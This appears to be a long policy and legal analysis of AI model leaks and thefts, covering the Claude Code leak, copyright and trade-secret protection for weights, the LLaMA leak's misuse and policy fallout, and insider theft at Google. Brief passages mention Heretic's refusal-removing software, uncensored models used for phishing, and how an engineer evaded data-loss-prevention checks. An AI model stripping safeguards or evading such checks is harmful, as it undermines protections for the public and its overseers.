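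*Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) describes the code as a "harness". The harness links the Claude model to the user's files and tools and decides how to handle each request. The archive did not include Claude's weights, so outsiders could study how Anthropic had built the product but still had to pay Anthropic or use another company's model to run it.

Users copied the leaked code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent a takedown notice the same day. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, most of which had nothing to do with the leak. The person who uploaded the code had put it in a fork of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which other people had forked for ordinary reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson said the repository named in the notice belonged to the same network as the public one, so the notice affected more repositories than the company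 intended (AI News, *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos*, 2026).

Anthropic had stated that most forks infringed as much as the original, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Meta had said the same about forks of llama-dl, but those were likely to contain llama-dl, whereas a fork in Anthropic's case could easily predate the leak. The developer Theo lost a fork in which he had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions for Claude. Another developer's fork contained skills, examples and documentation.

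Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the removals were unintentional. Anthropic narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled, and GitHub restored the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* relayed a report that Anthropic had removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the code, and lawyers repeated a similar number two weeks later. The number of repositories with leaked code was probably much closer to a hundred.

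Even the correct removals did not stop the code from spreading. *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, a French report, found that copies were still easy to get on GitHub and had appeared on Codeberg, a German host. According to the report, the DMCA does not directly apply to Codeberg. European law also protects source code and requires hosts to deal with complaints about illegal material, so Anthropic could still have sought removal there, but it would have had to start again under different rules.

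A programmer had also used AI to translate the code into Python. The translation gathered 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in one day. Freire (2026) explains in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that Anthropic could object if the translation copied its programmers' creative choices, such as how they organised the code, but not if it copied only the ideas and functions. AI had reportedly written about 90 percent of Claude Code. US copyright covers work by people, so Anthropic's rights might extend only to what its engineers had selected, arranged or revised. The Python version was still online in mid-April.

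### What disappeared and what stayed

Takedown notices removed some of the most convenient copies from a few large websites, but had no effect on torrents or on files that people had already saved. By the time GitHub disabled llama-dl, llama.cpp had been running LLaMA on laptops for ten days, and the Stanford team had announced Alpaca.

A faster response would probably not have changed much. Anthropic complained within a day and still faced copies on other hosts and a rewritten version. The law also leaves it to the copyright owner to find and report each new copy.

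The notices may have deterred universities and established companies, which had more to lose by building on files that Meta had publicly called infringing, more than anonymous hobbyists, who could ignore the complaint. This effect is hard to separate from that of Meta's licence, which already gave careful researchers a reason to keep their LLaMA-based weights private.

Hosts may become more willing to question weak complaints. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that GitHub removed 47,228 projects in 2025, a record. It also reports GitHub's view that the US Supreme Court's ruling in Cox v. Sony gives platforms more room to side with developers. If a host faces less risk when it leaves disputed material online, it can more easily ask a complainant why copyright should cover model weights, which are files of numbers.

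### Whether copyright protects weights

No court in the United States has settled whether copyright protects model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent and judged protection for weights less likely than for source code. The fullest analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), in which Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, say they think copyright probably does not cover weights in most cases.

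Henderson and Lemley's main objection to copyright in model weights is that no person writes them. US copyright requires a human author who controls the creative elements of a work. Meta's developers chose the training data, the architecture and the training method, but a computer calculated the billions of weights. If an engineer repeated the training with the same choices but different random starting numbers, almost every weight would be different. Henderson and Lemley compare this to the US Copyright Office's view that prompts are like instructions to a commissioned artist, which do not make the person who gives them the author of the picture.

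The developer could reply that choosing data and methods is creative. A photographer owns a photograph without having placed each pixel. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices make the trainer an author. The argument seems better for a model like NovelAI's, for which Anlatan selected a smaller, cleaner set of pictures to get a particular look, than for a general model trained on much of the internet. Even so, Anlatan's choices shaped how the model behaved but did not specify the values of its weights.

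The second objection is that weights are functional. US copyright law excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and a model's weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. But copyright protects software, which is also functional. A US appeals court held in 1983 that copying Apple's programs in object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, could infringe copyright even though people cannot easily read object code. A person who downloads LLaMA likewise makes an exact copy of the whole file.

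Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is usually a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. I find this distinction persuasive because the 1983 ruling protected the programmer's writing in a different form, and a checkpoint contains no such writing.

A third possibility is to treat the weights as a compilation. Copyright can protect a collection of facts if someone selected or arranged them creatively, but effort alone is not enough. Developers typically gather and filter web pages with automated tools, which leaves little creative selection to protect. A carefully chosen dataset might qualify, but the developer would then have to show that the model was substantially similar to it, which is difficult because the dataset consists of pictures or text and the model consists of numbers.

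The code that runs a model is much easier to protect than the weights. This helped Anlatan, whose leak included code, but it would do little for most developers, because someone who has the weights can run them with a different program instead of the developer's code, as LLaMA's users did with llama.cpp.

EU law is similarly unsettled. Copyright there requires a work to reflect its author's own free and creative choices, and Henderson and Lemley cite a 2021 article that reaches much the same conclusion about models under EU law. The EU also has a separate right that protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble, even if they involved no creativity. Developers invest heavily in their models, but the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually. A checkpoint fits this definition poorly because a single weight means almost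 nothing without the others.

The UK has a similar database right and an unusual rule that could help developers more. Its 1988 copyright act protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that organised and paid for training would be a natural candidate for author. It would still have to show that weights are a type of work the act covers and that they are original, which is an awkward requirement for a work with no human author. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule, and no reported case seems to have applied it to weights.

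### Lawsuits over training data

The best-known copyright cases about AI concern whether developers infringed other people's rights by training on their books, pictures or songs. In June 2025, a US judge ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. According to Barry Sookman (2025), the court called the use "highly transformative" and found that the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. The ruling was about Meta's use of the books and did not give Meta a copyright in the weights.

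A related question is whether weights contain copies of the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the US statute gives no clear answer. Under the statute, a copy is an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, perhaps with the help of a machine, so a model that reliably repeats a poem might count as a copy of it. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in the Getty case that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. The same month, however, a court in Munich found that the weights of OpenAI's models contained reproductions of memorised song lyrics.

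These cases also make some arguments awkward for developers. A company might claim that its model is a compressed store of text it wrote itself, so copying the model copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any AI company would say this in court, since authors are using the same theory against the industry. Critics accused Meta and Anthropic of hypocrisy for relying on copyright after training on other people's work. But a company can consistently say that training is lawful and that copying its source code isn't. It would be more inconsistent to claim that weights contain protected writing only when the writing is its own.

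### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law suits weights better than copyright does, at least until the weights leak, because it doesn't require a human author or creativity. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the definition that most US states use, under which a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. EU countries and the UK use a similar definition. Owners can ask for damages and court orders, and some thefts can lead to prison.

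The strength of a developer's claim under this law would depend on how it had treated the weights. Anlatan would have had a good claim against the person who broke into its private repository, if it had known whom to sue. Mistral shared its model with selected customers, presumably under contracts that required confidentiality, but its chief executive's remark that it had distributed the model "quite openly" would have weakened its claim. Meta's claim would have been weaker still, because it sent LLaMA to many researchers under a licence that set no rules for storing the files and allowed some redistribution.

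Publication largely ends trade secret protection. The leaker may remain liable for the loss, but information that everyone can get is no longer secret, and a court order against one website would not make it secret again. In 2004, a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against a man who had republished software for unlocking DVDs, because the software had by then spread so widely that there was probably no secret left. A developer whose model weights have spread through a popular torrent is in much the same position as the party that sought that order.

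The DMCA takedown procedure does not cover trade secrets. GitHub accepts DMCA notices only for copyright complaints, so a developer whose only claim is a trade secret would normally need a court order, which takes longer than getting a host to remove the files. This difference in speed may explain why companies describe leaked weights as copyrighted even though the claim is uncertain.

### Contracts and the Heretic dispute

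A contract can protect weights whether or not copyright does, but only against people who agreed to it. LLaMA's licence bound the researcher who leaked the model, but not the strangers who downloaded the torrent. Henderson and Lemley point out that people often re-upload even openly released models with the licence altered or missing, so later users may never see the original terms.

Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows, reasoning that Congress has already decided the matter. Other courts are more willing to enforce such terms. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its model's terms, though some had suspended accounts. To show how little licence terms can achieve alone, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people had used Meta's open-weight models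 for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

In 2026, Meta acted more firmly against Heretic, a project that makes free software for removing a model's trained refusals. Heretic had published altered versions of Llama models that Meta itself had released, so the dispute did not involve leaked weights. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a company acting for Meta sent the project a legal notice, and Heretic removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled.

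Meta's legal grounds are not public. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* guessed that Meta was relying on its licence, which is plausible. The Llama 3.1 licence, as published by CrowdStrike, requires every copy to include a copyright notice and every distributed model built from Llama 3.1 to have a name beginning with "Llama". It is unclear whether Heretic had broken these or any other terms. Heretic complied with the notice, so no court had to decide whether Meta's claim was valid.

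Heretic responded sarcastically, announcing that it was "recanting" the models and noting how far Llama had fallen in a public ranking. It also prepared for further complaints. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project copied its software to Codeberg and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one host.

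## Consequences for developers, users, misuse and policy

Meta never regained control of the leaked LLaMA weights. On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared on 4chan, it released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use. The effect of a leak depends on what would have happened if the weights had stayed private, and usually much the same thing would have happened a few months later. This applies both to the release of Llama 2 and to the spam, sexual deepfakes and Chinese military research that people have connected with leaked models.

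### Why Meta published Llama 2

Meta offered Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). It required a separate licence for services with more than 700 million users, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

The main change was permission for commercial use. Hobbyists had been running the first LLaMA since March, but its licence banned commercial use. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June that people widely respected the ban. The leak had therefore been of little use to businesses that followed the licence.

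The leak may still have influenced Meta's decision. Once the research licence no longer kept the weights from anyone, Meta had less to lose by publishing the next version. It had also seen what outsiders could do with a good model. When Fridman asked what the company had learned from the leak about releasing the next version safely, Zuckerberg talked about the fine-tuning recipes that outside projects had tried.

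There is also evidence that Meta favoured openness before the leak. GZERO Media reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed going open-source when the company was building the model and felt left behind by ChatGPT. This account is second-hand and wrongly describes the February release as open to all, when Meta vetted applicants. LeCun's best-known statement on the subject, "The platform that will win will be the open one", comes from a May interview that VentureBeat summarised. That was two months after the leak, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought beforehand. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research, defended the release strategy within days of the leak.

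Meta had business reasons too. Zuckerberg told his staff that people would need "a diverse array of AIs" instead of one. He wanted the next model to be infrastructure for Meta's own products, and he hoped many other products would use it as well. By mid-June, VentureBeat had relayed a report that Meta planned to allow commercial use of the model.

The LLaMA leak probably made Meta's decision to publish a commercially usable model easier, and perhaps quicker, but Meta would likely have published one anyway. Approved researchers at Stanford and elsewhere would have shown the company much of what outsiders could do with LLaMA.

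Meta still saw a use for gated releases. In 2024 comments to NTIA, it said it had given its Audiobox model only to a small group of researchers, because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice, and had declined to publish a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It also said that publishing a model might not make business sense, citing estimates that training the next generation of language models would cost over $1 billion.

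That consideration seems to have grown more important. In *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, Siegler relayed a 2025 New York Times report that Meta's new superintelligence laboratory had discussed changing the company's AI strategy. The Muse models, which succeeded Llama in 2026, launched as proprietary models, so the 2023 leak had not permanently committed Meta to openness.

### What the leaks cost other people

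Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024, less than five months after miqu leaked. In September 2025, it raised another €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The leak of one old model did not deter investors, though nobody can know whether they would have paid more if miqu had stayed private. Anlatan, NovelAI's owner, also stayed in business after its leak.

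The leaks may also have hurt people outside these companies. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, the economics paper about the NovelAI leak, used the model's sudden appearance to study a Chinese platform where customers commission art. Prices fell and orders rose for the kind of picture the model could draw. This helped customers and artists who could work faster, but hurt artists who couldn't. However, hobbyists were already fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on anime pictures, so artists would probably have faced the same competition soon even without the leak.

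### Spam, phishing and scams

"Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," Jeffrey Ladish, the security researcher, wrote when LLaMA leaked. (Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information.)

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who study exaggerated claims about AI, disagreed in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They thought under-reporting was an unlikely explanation because the press had reported plenty of other misuse, such as students cheating on homework and a news site publishing error-filled financial advice.

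Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that criminals had no shortage of text, because writing a spam email costs almost nothing and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. They cited a paper claiming that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork and said the paper's assumptions did not match how Nigerian scammers worked. Without that paper, the cost argument still has some force, but mainly for bulk email. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the biggest threat was a personalised conversation with the victim, which is expensive for a human scammer.

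They proposed a test. If reports of malicious use were still absent after a few months, people should rethink the risk.

Three months later, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Although they had every reason to cite serious misuse, their main example was that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model for spam and cybercrime. Judging by the letter, Kapoor and Narayanan had the stronger argument in 2023.

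A few months was too short a time to tell whether spammers would use any language model, leaked or not. In June 2023, Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that they would not, because cheaper methods existed, but some later did. TechSpot described AkiraBot, a program that promoted dubious search-engine services through website contact forms and chat boxes. It used a language model to write a different message for each site, which helped it get past spam filters, and it reached more than 80,000 websites in four months. The spammers used OpenAI's API, so they did not need leaked weights.

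Criminals have also used downloadable models. A study summarised by the AI Incident Database examined services that sell malicious uses of language models, with names such as DarkGPT and WolfGPT. Some relied on "uncensored" models, which are open models with few safety checks. Cisco Talos found one such model, OnionGPT, advertised on a hacking forum. To show how easily anyone could get a similar model, Talos used Llama 2 Uncensored, a hobbyist version of a model Meta published, to write a phishing email.

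In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys drew attention to open models running without safeguards. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), they found criminals exploiting thousands of open-source models, including Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The summary is AI-generated, and the entry's explanation makes the looser claim that the models "have led to or enable" such misuse. The figure probably refers to running copies, since Llama and Gemma, which are both available from their developers, are only two families.

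The published cases may understate the use of leaked models, because developers have no logs from private copies and investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a scam email. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that software could detect machine-written text reasonably well in bulk. Even if it can, an investigator would still have to show that LLaMA generated the text and that the copy used came from the leak.

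The timing also limits how much harm the leak could have caused. From July 2023, criminals could get a better model directly from Meta, so the LLaMA leak gave them a head start of about four and a half months. The documented misuse in that period was minor, and even the 4chan chatbot that produced hate speech may have run on an approved copy.

### Sexual images

Image models have done more obvious harm, and one leak is more directly linked to it. 4chan users reportedly used the leaked copy of Stable Diffusion to make celebrity deepfakes, which harmed the people depicted. But keeping that copy secret would have delayed such pictures by only five days, until the public release.

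In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley mentioned violent and sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, including deepfakes that "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". A footnote in the copy published by the U.S. Senate (2023) cites a 2019 article about some 15,000 deepfake videos, 96 percent of which were pornographic. The number does not describe Stable Diffusion, which did not exist until three years after the article.

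The worst harm associated with these models is child sexual abuse imagery. IEEE Spectrum singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5 in connection with such imagery, but that model was released deliberately rather than leaked.

NovelAI's models are harder to assess. The leak let people use them without an account that Anlatan could close, and hobbyists merged the weights into other models that could also be used to make abusive pictures. A picture does not normally show which models were merged, so even if investigators traced it to a merged model, they would still have to work out how much the NovelAI weights had contributed.

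### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

The most serious use connected with the first LLaMA came to light in November 2024, when Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's models. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the army's main research academy. Meta's licence banned military use, and Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, said that any use by the army was unauthorised.

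It isn't certain that the researchers used the model that leaked. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the base model was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but Meta did not release Llama 2 until July. Dawn's copy of the story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), also names Llama 2 but omits the release date, while OODA Loop's piece of the same title refers to "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also named Llama 2, but he described a model that was trained on one trillion tokens and that Meta introduced in a paper of February 2023, details that fit the first LLaMA. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) still names Llama 2.

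The best evidence of which model the Chinese researchers used is their own paper. In the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called their base model "LLaMA-13B", which most likely means the first LLaMA.

The abstract does not explain how the team got the weights. The lead institution was the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Meta had invited universities around the world to apply for access, so the team could have had an approved copy and then broken the licence. It could also have used a leaked copy, from the torrent or one of the many re-uploads. That is quite possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

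Without the leak, the researchers could have used Llama 2, which came in the same size and was available for anyone to download a year before their paper appeared. Cheung describes other researchers, at the state aviation company AVIC, who used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar. The combined system's scores improved by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied Llama 2 for simulated combat forces.

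ChatBIT was a modest achievement on the published evidence. Zhang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online. They compared it with Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers had made from LLaMA, using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. A model trained on military dialogues should match military reference answers better, so these gains do not establish that ChatBIT would be useful to a commander.

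Reuters made the result sound more impressive by reporting that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4". That figure seems to come from Vicuna's launch announcement, which informally compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, not GPT-4.

Pineau was sceptical for a different reason, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is unfair because the records only adapted LLaMA, which had already been trained on about a trillion tokens. Stanford adapted LLaMA into Alpaca with just 52,000 examples. Still, she had grounds to doubt what ChatBIT could do, since Reuters could not confirm its abilities and the researchers had not said whether it was in use. Cheung's conclusion that such work was improving China's defence capabilities goes further than the published tests support.

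### Research and trust

The strongest argument for giving outsiders a model's weights is that some research is impossible without them. Kapoor and Narayanan gave as examples research on whether language models build an internal picture of the world and on certain questions about bias and safety.

Meta had intended to support this research, so the leak mainly helped people who had been turned down or had not applied. There were many of them, and Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* describes how quickly programmers began to modify the model. Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who checked the leaked files, told The Verge that open systems would help prevent a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Shawn Presser looked forward to a model that ran on your own computer, learned from your emails and answered questions about your schedule.

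Some of this would have happened without LLaMA. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that it "wouldn't have made much difference" to progress whether Meta had released the model or not. He pointed to Falcon, a 40-billion-weight model from a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, which he considered better. The RedPajama project was also recreating LLaMA's training data, which did not require the weights. Manning's point holds better for the models than for the tools, because Falcon arrived about three months after the leak, and in those months volunteers built tools that later open models also used.

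Later leaks have also given researchers material to study, as miqu did for the statistical test of shared weights.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, however, warned that the leak would damage trust between companies and the academics they shared models with. Two months later, after someone leaked internal information about one of Google's models, Google researcher Lucas Beyer wrote that such leaks led to "less openness over time" and a worse place to work. His case involved a number rather than weights, but an employer that withholds such details for fear of leaks is unlikely to share the model itself.

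Later events give Biderman's warning mixed support. Meta became more open with its language models within months, the opposite of what she feared. Stability AI's research weights had leaked in 2022, but the company still shared SDXL 0.9 with academics the following year, and that model leaked too. But companies rarely announce a decision not to share a model, so the effect she predicted would be hard to see from outside. Meta released Audiobox only to a small group under a special programme, although it cited the danger of impersonation, not the LLaMA leak, as the reason.

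### The senators' letter

Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, sent their letter on 6 June 2023. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) linked the letter to a hearing the previous month at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified.

The senators accused Meta of failing to conduct "any meaningful risk assessment" before it released LLaMA, and of doing little to make the model refuse dangerous requests. They wrote that LLaMA would produce a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, a request ChatGPT would refuse. They also contrasted Meta's sparse account of its safety testing with the longer documents OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

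The comparison with ChatGPT was accurate, but trained refusals would have stopped only casual misuse of the leaked weights. The complaint about risk assessment was stronger. Meta had not planned to release LLaMA to the public, but it could have considered what would happen if an approved recipient did so.

The letter contained nine numbered questions and gave Meta nine days, until 15 June, to answer them. Besides asking how many researchers had received the weights, the senators wanted to know:

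- whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, and whom it had consulted;
- what it had done since to track LLaMA's spread and its use in fraud, including any takedown notices;
- whether it had changed its policy on sharing models;
- when it thought a model should not be public at all; and
- whether it had trained LLaMA on data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter. Its 2024 comments to NTIA partly answer the question about when to withhold a model by explaining why it restricted Audiobox, but Meta submitted them a year later and to a different part of government.

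Supporters of open models objected strongly to the letter. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "nasty gram". He worried that lawmakers could frighten companies out of publishing models without passing a law, and could then put pressure on the sites that host them. That worry about informal pressure is reasonable in general, but the senators had praised open-source software in the letter, and Meta became more open after it.

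William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI builds open-source tools, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, suspected that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, feared open competition, as it had once feared the free operating system Linux. OpenAI stood to gain from restrictions on its rivals, but neither man offered evidence that it had anything to do with the letter.

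Manning gave a better argument. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but considered the risk acceptable because the model was much smaller than the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and not dramatically larger than those already public. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, and EleutherAI had already published a model with 20 billion. Zuckerberg defended openness on similar grounds, telling Fridman that Meta would have to reconsider if its models approached superintelligence. However, size is an unreliable guide to ability, as LLaMA's results against the much larger GPT-3 had shown. Manning's conclusion about LLaMA has held up reasonably well, but his argument does not apply to a leak of the most capable model of its day, and he did not claim it did.

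### The leak in later policy

People drew opposite lessons from the leak. CyberScoop reported that, days afterwards, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter that each new public model meant "rolling the dice" on someone finding a dangerous ability in it. Clark said policy discussions were therefore moving towards controlling both the models and the computers that train them.

Meta cited leaks to argue against relying on keeping weights secret. It told NTIA in 2024 that closed models "create an illusion of security" because they can be leaked or stolen, and only the developer then knows enough to limit the damage. It wanted policy to focus on how companies deploy models rather than whether they release the weights. Meta was right that developers should plan for leaks. But secrecy still offers some protection, since most closed models are not known to have leaked, and a developer that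 publishes its weights gives up that protection entirely. Meta also had an interest in the outcome, because restrictions on open weights would have applied to Llama.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 recognised both the benefits of open weights and the risk that users would remove a model's safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied the question under that order, recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights yet. Its report mainly concerned models that developers publish on purpose.

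California's more recent SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with unauthorised copying directly. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The senators asked a similar question about LLaMA's safeguards after the leak, but SB 53 makes developers answer it in advance. The law would not have covered LLaMA, because it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the largest LLaMA took roughly 5 × 10²³, about half of one percent of that.

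## Thefts and breaches at AI companies not known to have taken weights

No company or government has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The NovelAI intruder stole closed models, but Anlatan had made them by modifying a model that anyone could download.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale theft, by which they meant distillation rather than stolen files, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Also in late 2026, CNN reported a warning from Google's Threat Intelligence Group that hackers were targeting "proprietary AI models and source code", but gave no example of a developer that had lost a model this way.

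In December, the Financial Times reported that unspecified security reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The story did not claim that anyone had used a vulnerability to take weights.

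Outsiders and employees have taken or reached other things of value at AI companies. Some of these incidents went unnoticed for months.

### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

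OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. According to the Times, they decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

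Some OpenAI employees worried that if one person could get in, China could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety there, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He said the dismissal was political. OpenAI disputed that and his description of its security.

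The public account does not explain how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted. The forum could have been useful to a competitor, since engineers discuss what worked and what failed, and a thief with a checkpoint would still need to know the model's architecture. But people don't normally post terabytes of weights on a forum, so the hacker would have needed another way to reach them, perhaps a password that someone had posted in a discussion. There is no public evidence that the hacker found one.

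### Linwei Ding's files from Google

Courts and prosecutors have documented the theft of Google's AI infrastructure files in much more detail. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and helped develop the software for its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges.

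Prosecutors said Ding first uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. This got past Google's data loss prevention system, software that looks for confidential material leaving a company's network. Such software often recognises a file by its name, format or label, and a newly made PDF may match none of these.

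Prosecutors accused him of taking more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the one that replaced it in February 2025. The Wire China later gave the prosecutors' figures as over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages, but at the trial the government concentrated on some 2,000 pages. The smaller number probably covers only the documents the government considered trade secrets, of which there were 105, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

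The trade secrets concerned the machines on which Google trains and runs its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics processors. Ding also took information about the software that lets the chips communicate and coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and about a network card Google designed to move data between them quickly. The list does not include model weights.

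#### What he did with the information

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. Ding went to China in late October 2022 and stayed for almost five months, joining meetings to raise money for the company. Prosecutors alleged that potential investors were told he owned a fifth of the business. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still employed by Google.

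Zhisuan planned to sell a system for training large models. It claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to a document quoted from the indictment in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The stolen files could have saved such a company a great deal of engineering, but to get a working model it would still have had to buy or make the chips, gather the data and do the training. Someone who stole weights could skip most of that work, but would learn much less about how to build the next model.

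#### How Google found out

Google had a chance to discover the theft in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to another personal account and a company investigator questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. According to evidence at trial, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so several days after he signed the statement.

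Three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as a company's chief executive. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that Google then checked its security cameras and found that someone else had scanned Ding's badge at his office while he was in China. Google cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched the record of his activity, where it found the earlier uploads.

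By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the end of the main series. Google had kept the records that exposed him, but it does not seem to have searched them thoroughly until it had another reason to distrust him. The investigator's visit shows that Google's monitoring caught one recent upload, but the company then relied on the uploader's word.

The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024. The public heard about the theft when agents arrested him on 6 March.

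#### Whether the method would work on weights

Ding's method suited documents. If each of the 14,000 pages held 3,000 characters of plain text, the collection would total about 42 megabytes, although diagrams and formatting would make the files larger. A one-terabyte checkpoint is about 24,000 times that size, too large to paste into a notes application. Someone stealing weights would need to copy the weight files directly, which should be easier to detect.

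It also isn't clear that Ding could have opened any weights. An engineer can know what hardware a model needs, or maintain the system that schedules its training, without permission to read its checkpoints. The Justice Department said he had access to confidential information related to models, which could include planning documents, the models themselves, or anything in between. Prosecutors do not appear to have accused him of trying to copy a model.

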